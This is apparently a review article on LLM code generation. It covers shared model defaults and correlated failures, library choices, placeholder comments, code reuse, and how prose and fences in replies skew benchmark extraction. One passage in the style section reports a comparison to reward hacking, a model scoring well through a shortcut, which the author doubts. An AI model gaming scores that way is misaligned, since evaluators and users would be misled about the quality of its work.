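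The pooled ordinary answers of all 24 models scored 6.69, below Gemma alone with the better prompt. The models tended to favour whichever of the two contrasting solutions was more popular among people (r = 0.695), so they share many of the same defaults. These defaults are also fairly hard to change. When the prompt named an approach that the model didn't normally use, the match with that approach rose from 15.4% to 34.7%, so most solutions still did something else.

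### When similar code is a problem

None of this shows that similar code is worse. *DivAlgo* scores only correct solutions, and a project usually needs just one correct solution. The common solution is often the easiest to read and review. More variety can also come with more errors. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 increased its diversity score from 1.85 to 3.73 but lowered its pass rate from 33.5% to 27.6%.

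Similarity becomes a problem when the shared approach is wrong. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs by different models fail on the same inputs. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The problems come from the same collection as those in the study of 86,726 failing programs.

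If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is:

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

If two programs each fail 4 of 20 tests independently, they should share 0.8 failures on average. Sharing three is about 3 standard deviations above that. Across all pairs of programs, the number of shared failures averaged 2.04 standard deviations above the expected number on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

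Part of this excess must come from differences in test difficulty. The formula treats all tests as equally hard, but two otherwise unrelated programs can both fail a hard test. The study also has no human-written programs for comparison, and earlier research found that programs written by human teams often fail together too.

Stronger models wrote code that looked less like other models' code, and they shared fewer failures with them. GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash were 0.80 standard deviations above the expected overlap, compared with 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely on generic solutions while stronger ones fit the code to the problem's constraints. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

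One problem fits that explanation well. Many programs repeated a step K times instead of calculating the answer directly, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 solutions with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

But a strong model still repeats itself, and its programs tend to fail together, which limits the value of running three programs and taking the majority answer. Majority voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which is 43% of the gain possible if the programs failed independently. When all three programs came from one model, the share was only 27%. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. That instruction is much vaguer than the one that worked for Gemma, which showed the model what to avoid.

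Varied programs can also contain the same mistake about the project. The three programs that add up unpaid orders could all use floats instead of `Money`. Their diversity score would still be 0.5, and a majority vote would select the wrong total.

### Default languages, libraries and styles

The most direct way to find a model's defaults is to leave a choice open and count what it picks. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight models from 2023 and 2024. The prompts for 525 Python tasks requested an external library without naming one. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. A task can have other valid solutions, so this is better evidence that the models use NumPy by default than that they were wrong to use it.

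Twist and colleagues also argue that the models use too few libraries, since each used between 32 and 39 although thousands are popular. That comparison isn't very fair, because the reference solutions for the same tasks use only 34 libraries in total.

The evidence is stronger for projects where the default language is a poor fit. The researchers described five new projects for which Python is usually too slow or otherwise unsuitable, such as a trading platform that must respond quickly, without specifying a language. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever chose Rust. The same models could evidently choose better when asked to rank languages for these projects, and their top recommendation matched the language they had used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

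In an existing project, developers have already made most of these choices. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents proposed to 1,832 public projects, each with its own libraries. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than the earlier models used. External libraries appeared in 5,823 of the changes, and only 345 changes added a new dependency, so the agents apparently used mostly what the projects already had. In this setting, a wide range of libraries is a sign that agents follow the project.

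Agents may also write features themselves by default. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects, such as "add feature flags" (switches that turn a feature on for some users). Custom code was the most common choice overall and appeared in 12 of 20 tool categories. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a later test with 810 choices, found that Claude Fable picked an outside product even less often than earlier models. Custom code can suit a small shop that needs only a few settings in a file, but a company that already pays for a feature-flag service would end up with two systems.

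Defaults can affect the style of the code as well. In functional languages such as Haskell, OCaml and Scala, programmers try to build programs from functions that return new values. Imperative code, which is more common in languages such as Java, gives a series of commands that change stored values. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perish or Flourish?*, had three OpenAI models solve 721 programming exercises in the three functional languages, and searched the code for imperative patterns:

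| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scala | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Haskell | 53% | 63% | 88% |
| OCaml | 57% | 42% | 80% |

These percentages probably overstate the problem. The search matched keywords, and in Haskell it counted heavy use of `if`-`then`-`else`, which is not imperative in itself. Scala is also designed to allow both imperative and functional code. The clearest case is the keyword `return`, which the style checker flagged 236 times and idiomatic Scala avoids.

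GPT-5, run with its reasoning turned off, solved far more exercises than the older models, but a smaller share of its correct code was free of style warnings. That share fell from 77% with GPT-4o to 57% with GPT-5 in Scala, and from 61% to 44% in OCaml. Lang and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by taking a shortcut. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 also solved harder exercises, whose solutions are probably longer and so more likely to trigger a warning.

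Some of these habits are easy to correct. A general request to repair the code raised the share of GPT-5's correct OCaml solutions that were clean from 44% to 87%, and detailed instructions raised it to 91%. In Scala, the same two methods raised the share from 57% to only 62% and 60%. Most of the OCaml warnings were about formatting, such as unnecessary semicolons and parentheses. Removing these is much simpler than reorganising a function that relies on `return`, which may explain the difference.

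### Placeholder code

In late 2023, programmers noticed that GPT-4 Turbo often left work unfinished and wrote comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* describes an early attempt to measure this. The developer of Aider, a tool that lets a model edit a project's files, built a benchmark of 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects.

Each task asked the model to move a function out of a class and update the calls to it. The functions didn't depend on the class, so this was close to cutting and pasting. A test then counted the nodes in the program's syntax tree, which represent elements such as names, calls and operators, but not comments. If a function had 150 nodes before the move and 10 afterwards, the model had left most of it out.

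Aider originally had models write each edit as a block of old text followed by its replacement. With that format, GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% and left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. The developer then switched to unified diffs, a standard format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The score rose to 61%, and only four tasks had placeholder comments. An older version of GPT-4 improved from 26% to 59%, although 28% of the files were too large for its context window.

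Aider suggests that a model is less likely to leave informal notes for a human reader in a diff because a diff looks like input for a program. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 36 more tasks with the new format, but only eight fewer tasks contained placeholder comments, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from edits that Aider could apply correctly. Popular tricks such as offering the model a $2,000 tip, or telling it that the user had no hands, lowered the score with both formats.

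Li and colleagues found placeholders in code by models from 2024 and 2025, so the problem outlasted GPT-4 Turbo. Agents can also write too much code. Kadam's review of 628 studies, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), cites a measurement in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects.

### Reuse of existing functions

Complete, varied and idiomatic code can still duplicate something the project already has. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) measures this with a benchmark called RepoReuse, which consists of 75 series of five tasks in established Python libraries. Each task describes the desired behaviour without naming any of the library's functions, and a new agent session starts each task from the code the previous session left.

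GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and, for each one, a reference solution that calls existing functions. The reuse rate is the share of these functions that the agent's code also calls. If the reference solution for a task in the shop calls `audit()` and `unpaid_total()`, and the agent calls only `audit()`, the rate is 50%. An agent that calls a different existing function for the same job gets no credit, so the rate somewhat understates sensible reuse.

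Ma and colleagues tested four models, each in two agent programs. Reuse of the library's own functions ranged from 48.9% for Qwen3.7-plus to 75.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GPT-5.6 Terra at about 62%. Reuse of functions the agent had written in earlier tasks ranged from 67.0% to 86.4%, even though the prompt listed them and encouraged the agent to use them.

The researchers also recorded which functions the agents opened, which helps separate missing context from failure to use it. The agents opened at least 98.9% of their own earlier functions, so failure to find the code can't explain why they bypassed up to a third of them. Finding the library's functions was a bigger obstacle, since agents opened only 35% to 61% of them.

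Ma and colleagues count a function as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that it calls. After the first task, 13.8% of the series contained a rewritten function, and after the fifth, 50.8% did. This sounds as if the agents got steadily worse, but the count is cumulative and can never fall. If every task had the same 13.8% chance of adding the first duplicate, the share after five tasks would be:

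1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ ≈ 52%

A constant rate would therefore produce almost the same increase. The agents' use of their own functions is better evidence of decline, falling from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth.

Ma and colleagues then changed what the prompt told Qwen3.7-plus about its earlier work. The code itself stayed in the project in all three conditions:

| Information in the prompt | Own functions reused | Series with a rewritten function, average over five tasks | Tests passed |
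| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.0% | 65.1% | 72.4% |
| List of earlier functions, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 46.7% | 71.9% |
| Full source code of earlier work | 29.2% | 70.7% | 70.2% |

The list more than doubled reuse, while the full source code had no benefit. It isn't clear why, because only the prompt with the list also encouraged reuse. That encouragement may explain most of the difference, and testing it separately would need a fourth condition with the full source code and the same encouragement. With the list, the agent also explored less of the library, and its reuse of the library's own functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. The test scores barely changed.

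General requests for better code seem to help less than specific information. In Kadam's single-attempt tests of four models, instructions about quality increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model. The review also describes *SlopCodeBench*, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Guidance about quality made the first version less verbose, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly as without it. By contrast, agents in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always followed a written rule that named the exact convention.

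Amplifying quotes Claude Code's standing instruction to "use existing libraries and utilities, and follow existing patterns". This is more specific than a request for good code, but it doesn't name the available utilities. In the shop, an agent with this instruction would still have to search for `audit()` unless the prompt named the function.

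## How often replies mix code with prose, and what it does to test scores

A benchmark can count correct code as a failure when the reply also contains prose or code fences. The effect on scores depends on how often models add them and how well the test harness (the software that runs the benchmark's tests) removes them.

The most detailed count comes from *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, early 2024), which tested eleven models on translating short programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. The models were versions of CodeLlama, Magicoder, WizardCoder and Mixtral, all released in the second half of 2023, with between 1 and 46.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. There were 3,820 translation tasks, 191 for each of the 20 combinations of source and target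 language.

### Six formats and one usable reply

One of the researchers sorted 440 replies to each of two prompts by format. In the invented examples below, the model has to write a line of Python that prints a sum, and "fence" stands for a line of three backticks:

| Format | Without extra text | With extra text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare code | `print(a + b)` | `print(a + b)`, "This prints the sum." |
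| Fenced code | fence, `print(a + b)`, fence | "Here is the code:", fence, `print(a + b)`, fence |
| Unbalanced backticks | `print(a + b)`, fence | `print(a + b)`, fence, "This prints the sum." |

A reply can go straight to a compiler only if it contains nothing but code. The share of such replies depended heavily on the prompt. A prompt from an earlier study, which gave the source program and ended with a cue such as "Python Code:", produced directly usable code 59.5% of the time. The team's own basic prompt, which described the model as a skilled developer and told it to respond with code only, did so 26.4% of the time. The remaining replies needed cleaning.

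The paper's abstract reports that between 26.4% and 73.7% of the translations needed cleaning. The lower figure is evidently an error, because 26.4% is the share that needed no cleaning with the basic prompt. The correct range is 40.5% to 73.6%.

When the basic prompt told models to output only code, 59.3% of their replies still included other text. With the older prompt, which gave no such instruction, 32.7% did. The prompts also differ in other ways, so the instruction may not have caused the increase. The older prompt ends with "Python Code:", and the most natural continuation of that is code. The basic prompt followed the chat format recommended for each model, which probably encouraged a chat-style answer.

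### Finding the code by its fence

Macedo and colleagues then tried to extract the code with a regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern that software can search for. Their pattern runs over the prompt and the reply together:

1. Find the word "Response", which marks the end of the instructions.
2. Move forward to the first fence.
3. Skip the name of the programming language, if one follows the fence.
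4. Take everything up to the closing fence.

This works only if the reply contains a fence, so they also changed the prompt to ask for fenced code and to end with the opening fence, which left the model to write the program and close the block. In a sample of 440 replies, the pattern found a match in 95.45% and extracted pure source code in 92.73%. The other 12 matches, all from Mixtral, contained ordinary sentences.

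Mixtral also used a format that the researchers call re-wrapped code. The prompt had already opened a code fence, but the model wrote something like "Here is the equivalent code:" and then opened a second fence for the program. The extraction pattern matched this second fence as the closing one, so it extracted the introduction instead of the program.

The team then ran all 3,820 tasks and measured accuracy, the share of translations that ran and gave the right output:

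| Model | Basic prompt, whole reply tested | Basic prompt, pattern applied | Fence-opening prompt, pattern applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.51% | 0% | 38.12% |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0% | 43.12% | 43.30% |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0% | 15.42% | 43.85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.28% | 35.60% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 4.92% | 20.98% | 31.92% |

(The paper's text at one point gives 35.74% as the average accuracy for the last column. That figure is the average compilation rate for the middle one.)

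The first two columns are the most informative comparison because the prompt is the same and the models always output the most likely token, so only the extraction differs. Magicoder-S-CL moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top even though its code was the same.

CodeLlama 13B moved the other way because it usually returned code without a fence. The pattern found a fence in only 0.68% of its replies, and the harness discarded nearly all the others, including correct programs. *LLMSecCode* (Rydén, Schiller and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing models on secure coding, avoids this problem by testing the whole reply when it finds no fenced block. When there are fenced blocks, it takes only the first, so it loses part of any program that a model splits over several blocks.

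Mixtral's compilation rate fell from 53.51% with the basic prompt to 0% with the prompt intended to help. The researchers read 350 of its replies, and all were in a format that their pattern wasn't designed to handle. The 92.73% extraction rate also looks a little high, because the pattern matched 60.4% of Mixtral's replies on the full set of tasks, yet none of the extracted text compiled. If none of those matches was a program, the pattern extracted code from at most 88% of all replies.

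The top models in the three columns are CodeLlama 13B, Magicoder-S-CL and WizardCoder Python 34B, respectively, while Mixtral comes fifth, second and last. A choice of model based on any one column would therefore depend partly on the harness.

### How much of a score belongs to the extractor

Let c be the share of replies that contain a correct program, and e the share of those programs that reach the tests intact. The measured score is then:

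score = c × e

Suppose model A writes a correct program 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time. If the test harness extracts half of A's correct programs and 90% of B's from their replies, A scores 30% and B scores 36%, so B ranks higher even though it writes fewer correct programs.

Something similar happened to comparisons of GPT-4 with itself. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of two models on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. The prompt asked for "the code only", and the researchers sent each reply to the site's automatic judge, first unchanged and then without the non-code text. Dividing the first score by the second gives an estimate of e for unprocessed replies, if the cleaning recovered every correct program:

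| Model version | Passed unchanged | Passed after cleaning | Estimated e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% | 4% |

After the replies were cleaned, GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems in June, up from 26 three months earlier. On the unchanged replies, it appears to have lost most of its programming ability over the same period, because the June version had started to put Markdown fences around its code. The fences are useful in a chat window, but they cause an error when the reply is run as a program.

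In an experiment outside programming, the choice of extraction rule alone changed a model's measured accuracy by almost 36 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) saved one set of answers by Qwen3-8B, a small model, to 1,319 school mathematics problems and scored them with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave an accuracy of 90.37%, taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and searching for typical phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

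Poor extraction doesn't always change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its answer extraction for Korean test questions, and the order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.99). The formula predicts this when e is similar for every model, because all the scores then shrink by about the same factor. A misleading comparison is most likely when a study compares models that format their replies differently, or follows one model through an update that changes its formatting.

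The effect can still be large with a newer harness. *CodeTransBenchmark* tested eight open models on 67,071 translations. Its extractor, which scores each line for signs of code or prose, changed measured accuracy by about 53% on average, enough to turn a score of 30% into 46%. The models were compressed versions that run on local machines, and they often ignored instructions about format, so the figure is weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

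### Replies from models of 2025 and 2026

Counts like Macedo and colleagues' are hard to find for current models that write source code. Researchers still clean the replies, but they rarely report how many needed it. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) says replies "frequently" contain explanations and Markdown, but gives no rate. Its software also removes the reasoning that some models write before their answer, and handles code fences that never close because the reply was cut off.

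*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4,000 test suites collected between March and June 2026 from models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts asked for only Python code, with "no markdown, no explanations", but the study's software still removed code fences and prose. This could mean that the models often ignored the instruction, or only that the researchers were careful.

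Many of these test suites failed to run even after cleaning, for reasons unrelated to prose. Most of Claude's failures came from prompts that miscapitalized the name of the class under test, which Claude copied into its import statement as instructed. A test set-up can therefore lower a model's score through errors in its prompts as well as through how it handles format.

The best recent numbers are for JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, asked nine models to answer questions in JSON only, and recorded 3,997 attempts in August 2026. The software that checked the replies accepted no fences, so every fenced reply counted as a failure:

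| Model | Attempts, including retries | Fenced replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 640 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 41 (13%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 502 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 0 |

The five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of GPT-5.6) produced no fenced replies either. Haiku used a fence in all 475 of its first attempts. After receiving an error message about invalid JSON, it dropped the fence in 310 of the 475 second attempts and in every later one. Introductory prose appeared in only nine attempts, all by Sonnet 4.6.

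Whether a reply mixes code with prose therefore now depends mostly on the model, at least for JSON. Newer releases don't always do it less, since Sonnet 5 used fences and the older Sonnet 4.6 did not. It is uncertain whether the rates are similar for source code, where chat training could easily make mixed output more common.

Verma also found that only 48% of the fenced replies were valid after the fence was removed. Most of the others contained text that exceeded a length limit, but the original error message had reported only the invalid JSON. Programs can also be wrong even when the fence is easy to find. The fence pattern matched 99% of Magicoder-S-CL's replies, but fewer than half of its translations were correct.

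### Fences that close too early

Even a model that always uses fences can misplace them, mainly when a fenced block has to contain another one, as in a Markdown tutorial with code examples. Under the usual rules of Markdown, a fence with a language name after it can open a block but can't close one. A bare fence closes the open block if it has at least as many backticks as the opening fence. If the inner and outer fences both have three, the fence meant to end the first example closes the outer block instead.

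*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measured how often models break code fences when writing Markdown documents. The study took 248 requests for such documents from public logs of real conversations and sent them to 16 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models put 7.2% of their replies inside an outer fence that nobody had requested. Of those replies, 17.5% had broken fences, compared with 0.77% of the rest, for an overall rate of 1.97%. The study chose requests for documents that would plausibly contain code, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

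One user asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a four-slide presentation about bit masks as a Markdown file. The model wrapped the 95-line file in a three-backtick fence, used the same fence for the C examples inside it, and told the user to save the file as `slides.md`. The result still looked like a plausible presentation on screen, but an extractor that followed the Markdown rules returned only lines 2 to 22, which end in the middle of an example on the second slide.

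A fourth backtick on the outer fence would have prevented this, but most models don't seem to add one. When Lee and Kang asked for the whole document in a fence, six of seven newer models broke the boundaries in at least 96% of their replies. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 34.7%. These prompts were designed to be difficult. For plain documents with correct fences, even a simple pattern recovered the code 98% of the time.

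Natural language inside a program can cause the same kind of collision. Python programmers usually put a function's description between triple quotation marks. When the description had to include those marks, which few real functions require, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote invalid Python in all 15 attempts because the marks ended the description early.

### Fences and sentences saved into files

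Stray fences can also end up in the files that coding agents write. Lee and Kang list a 2026 bug report about the code editor VS Code, in which the AI assistant's file-creation tool added extra fences around content that already contained Markdown code blocks. They also list related reports for products from Google, OpenAI and JetBrains, mostly about the display of nested blocks. Bug reports show that these problems occur, but not how often.

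There is even less evidence about chat sentences saved into source files. Agent benchmarks usually report whether the final tests pass, so a sentence that the agent notices and deletes before then doesn't affect the score. In a Python file, the agent will probably notice it the first time it runs the code. A sentence such as "Here is the updated version" can remain much longer in a README file or a code comment because it breaks nothing there.

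## Methods for separating code from prose

The simplest methods for extracting code from a mixed reply use only punctuation and line endings, while others use a list of keywords or a full parser for the language. Developers can also have the model write in a format that keeps prose and code apart, but these formats introduce errors of their own.

### Detectors for e-mails and bug reports

Programmers mixed code with prose in e-mails long before language models did, and researchers studying those e-mails had to separate the two. *Extracting Source Code from E-Mails* (Bacchelli, D'Ambros and Lanza, around 2010) tested simple rules on 1,864 messages from five Java projects. Each rule classifies a single line by whether it contains code. Precision is the share of flagged lines that contain code, and recall is the share of code lines that the rule flags.

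| A line counts as code if it | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| contains a special character, such as a semicolon or curly bracket | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| ends in a semicolon or curly bracket, or contains a method call | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| meets the second rule or starts with a Java keyword | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The researchers added the keyword rule to catch declarations such as `public class Foo()`, where the curly bracket comes on the next line. The rule also flags English lines that start with a word like "for", which probably explains much of the lost precision.

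The second rule works well on Java code because Java statements end in semicolons. It would miss all four lines of the shop's `check_credit_limit` function, which is in Python. None of them ends in a semicolon or curly bracket, and the rule detects a function call only if a dot comes before the name, as in `customer.save()`.

*Identifying non-natural language artifacts in bug reports* (2021) describes infoZilla, a tool that uses island parsing, which recognises fragments that match a grammar and skips everything between them. In *Content Classification of Development Emails*, Bacchelli, Dal Sasso and colleagues combined parsing with machine learning to sort lines into prose, code, patches, error traces and junk. Only 2.8% of the 67,792 lines in their sample were source code. Replies to programming requests usually contain a much larger share of code, so precision figures from e-mails don't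 apply directly to them.

*Natural Language or Not (NLoN)* (Mäntylä, Calefato and Claes, 2018) describes a classifier that learns from labelled lines how much weight to give each clue, such as the last character, the share of special characters and the number of very common English words. The list of common words leaves out "for" and "while" because both are also programming keywords. Given one line of prose and one line of something else, the classifier gave the prose line the higher prose score about 98% of the time when it had trained on text from the same source. For e-mails, this fell to 91% when it had trained only on issue comments and chat messages. A detector for model replies would therefore probably need to train on examples of model replies.

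### Scoring each line

*CodeTransBenchmark* uses similar clues, but with fixed points. Its software takes the whole reply and gives each line a score, with positive points for signs of code and negative points for signs of prose:

| In the line | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Semicolon at the end | +1 |
| Comment marker | +1 |
| Braces, parentheses or brackets | +1 |
| Indentation | +1 |
| Programming keyword | +1 each |
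| Operator or comparison | +1 each |
| Name in camelCase or snake_case | +1 each |
| Parenthesis directly after a word, as in `audit(` | +1 each |
| Inline code in Markdown | −2 each |
| Bullet or list number at the start | −5 |
| Typical opening of an explanation | −20 |

Code fences are neutral. If a fence is missing or unmatched, the software uses the scores to decide where the code starts and ends, then repairs the fences. For Java, it also renames the main class to match the file name, as the compiler requires.

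Four invented lines show how the points add up:

| Line | Points | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `return a + b;` (indented) | Indentation, `return`, `+` and the semicolon | 4 |
| Here is the translated code: | −20 for the opening, +1 because `is` is a Python keyword | −19 |
| The loop waits for input if both calls return early. | "for", "if" and "return" | 3 |
| `x = y` | `=` | 1 |

The scoring handles the first two lines easily. The third line is plain English but scores higher than the assignment below it, so no cut-off can classify both correctly. This problem is worse in Python because "and", "or", "not", "in", "with" and "from" are keywords. The scores are therefore most useful for finding the edge of a block of code, where several lines in a row score as code or as prose.

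*CodeTransBenchmark* compares this method, which it calls flexible extraction, with three simpler ones on the same replies from eight older open models. The figures below are the percentages of translations that passed all their tests. The average is a simple mean over the eight models:

| Extraction method | Codestral | Llama 3 | Mixtral | Average of all eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the fences | 23.68% | 11.25% | 15.61% | 13.9% |
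| Also remove lines with known opening phrases | 53.30% | 17.41% | 21.52% | 19.8% |
| Assume a fixed format | 53.57% | 0.00% | 5.40% | 13.6% |
| Flexible extraction | 56.29% | 17.91% | 23.14% | 21.2% |

The fixed format requires the reply to continue an opening fence from the prompt. It fails for Llama 3 the same way Macedo and colleagues' fence pattern failed for Mixtral.

Flexible extraction was the best method for every model, but a list of opening phrases provided about four fifths of its average gain over removing fences. Line scoring and fence repair added only 1.4 points. The average gain was as high as 53% largely because of Codestral, a model trained specifically on code, which often added explanations. For the other seven models together, the gain was about 30%.

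### Checking the syntax

A parser checks text against the full grammar of a language and builds a syntax tree. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) use one in SAFIM, their benchmark from *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks*. In each of its 17,720 tasks, a model must fill a gap in a program. For chat models, the software first extracts the code with regular expressions.

The parser handles output from models that fill the gap correctly and then keep writing. When the gap is a block of code, the parser removes lines from the end of the output, one at a time, until the remaining lines fit into the syntax tree as one block and the rest of the program keeps its original indentation or brace levels.

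Suppose the gap is the body of a loop over a customer's unpaid orders, and a model returns this:

```text
        total = total + order.amount
    customer.balance = customer.balance + total
This adds the unpaid orders to the balance.
```

The last line isn't valid Python, so the software removes it. The second line is valid but belongs after the loop, so the software removes it too and keeps only the first. If the original program already updates the balance after the loop, checking only for valid syntax would keep the second line, and the program would update the balance twice and charge the customer double.

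This method trims only from the end, so if an introductory sentence gets past the regular expressions, the software deletes the whole reply before it reaches that sentence. A genuine syntax error in the middle of the code also causes the software to delete everything after it. The lines before the error may still form a valid program, which makes it look as if the model stopped too early.

Some prose also parses as code. Python's parser accepts `Done` as a reference to a variable and `Note: important` as a variable with a type annotation.

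### Several valid blocks in one reply

Valid syntax doesn't prove that the software has picked the right block. Suppose the shop's developer asks for a correction to `check_credit_limit`. The reply quotes the faulty function, gives the corrected version and ends with an example call, each in its own fence. All three blocks are valid Python, but the usual rules for choosing one can go wrong:

| Rule | Result |
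| --- | --- |
| Take the first block | The old function, with the bug |
| Take the last block | Only the example call |
| Take the longest block | The old function, if the correction made it shorter |
| Join all the blocks | The corrected function, plus an example call that runs whenever the file loads |

Requiring the block to define `check_credit_limit` excludes the example call but not the old function. Running the tests on every block and accepting any that passes would give the model up to three attempts, while the score would still appear as pass@1. It is fairer to ask for exactly one block and record a reply with several candidates as ambiguous.

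### Code inside JSON or XML

A prompt can also ask for a structured reply, with one field for the explanation and another for the code. A standard JSON parser can then separate the two without guessing:

```json
{"explanation": "Rejects large orders.",
 "code": "if total > limit:\n    audit(\"order_rejected\")\n"}
```

JSON output requires the model to write the program as a string, in which a line break becomes `\n` and a quotation mark becomes `\"`. Models sometimes escape the line breaks twice and write `\\n`. This decodes to a backslash followed by the letter n, so the whole program ends up on one line. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues found in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) that pass rates fall to nearly zero if the extractor doesn't correct this.

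Replacing a backslash and an n with a real line break can also break valid code. A Python string such as `"first\nsecond"` is supposed to contain those two characters, and the replacement would split it across two lines. It is safer to try the replacement only when the code doesn't parse.

Code inside XML tags can keep its quotation marks and line breaks, but `<` and `&` have special meanings in XML, so a model may write `&lt;` and `&amp;` instead. Jadhav and colleagues' extractor converts these back, which can change a correct program if the model didn't encode its code. For example, `text.replace("<", "&lt;")` prepares text for a web page. The extractor would turn it into `text.replace("<", "<")`, which is still valid but does nothing.

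In early tests, JSON also lowered the quality of the code. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* compares ways for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to return their solutions to 133 Python exercises. The most reliable was a copy of the whole file in an ordinary code fence, with the file's name just before it. Function calls, which return JSON, did worse for every model. GPT-3.5 often called a non-existent function named `python` instead of the ones provided, with an entire program as its argument.

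Aider's developer ran a similar test in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, gives the pass rates, each an average of five runs:

| Model | Code in Markdown | Code in JSON |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8% | 57.6% |

The August version of GPT-4o also had a strict mode, which forces the reply to be valid JSON with the requested fields. It scored 56.9% in that mode, so unreadable JSON can't have caused the lower score. The model must have written worse code or made mistakes inside the string.

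### Does a required format still make code worse?

Jadhav and colleagues' study suggests that the answer depends on the model. They gave five OpenAI models the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. The prompts combined three formats with three personas, such as a senior Python developer, and three levels of urgency, up to a production outage that threatened someone's job. The format was only an instruction in the prompt, without a strict mode. These are the average pass rates over the nine prompts with each format:

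| Model | Free-form | JSON | XML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 75.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |

JSON lowered the scores of the two GPT-4o models by less than three points, and XML raised them. The GPT-4.1 models' scores changed by about a point at most.

The paper's main finding is that constraints can combine badly. To measure this, Jadhav and colleagues add the separate effects of the format, the persona and the urgency to the score for a plain prompt, and compare the sum with the actual result:

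interaction = actual score − (plain score + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect)

For GPT-4o mini, the largest interaction was −12.2 points, from combining JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The model scored 73.2%, compared with the 85.4% predicted from the sum of their separate effects. The plain prompt scored 73.8%, so the combination solved just one problem fewer out of 164. JSON and moderate urgency had each raised the score on their own, but those gains did not add up in the combination. For GPT-4o, none of the eight triple combinations scored below the plain prompt.

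The results for the fifth model, o3-mini, are odd: 59.8% with the plain prompt, 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with XML. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 11 points, but its figures show a gain of nearly 29. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the model's hidden reasoning benefits from a clear output template. But the other changes to the prompt also raised the score by 20 points or more, so the plain-prompt score is the outlier. Failure to extract code from the free-form replies to that prompt is at least as plausible an explanation.

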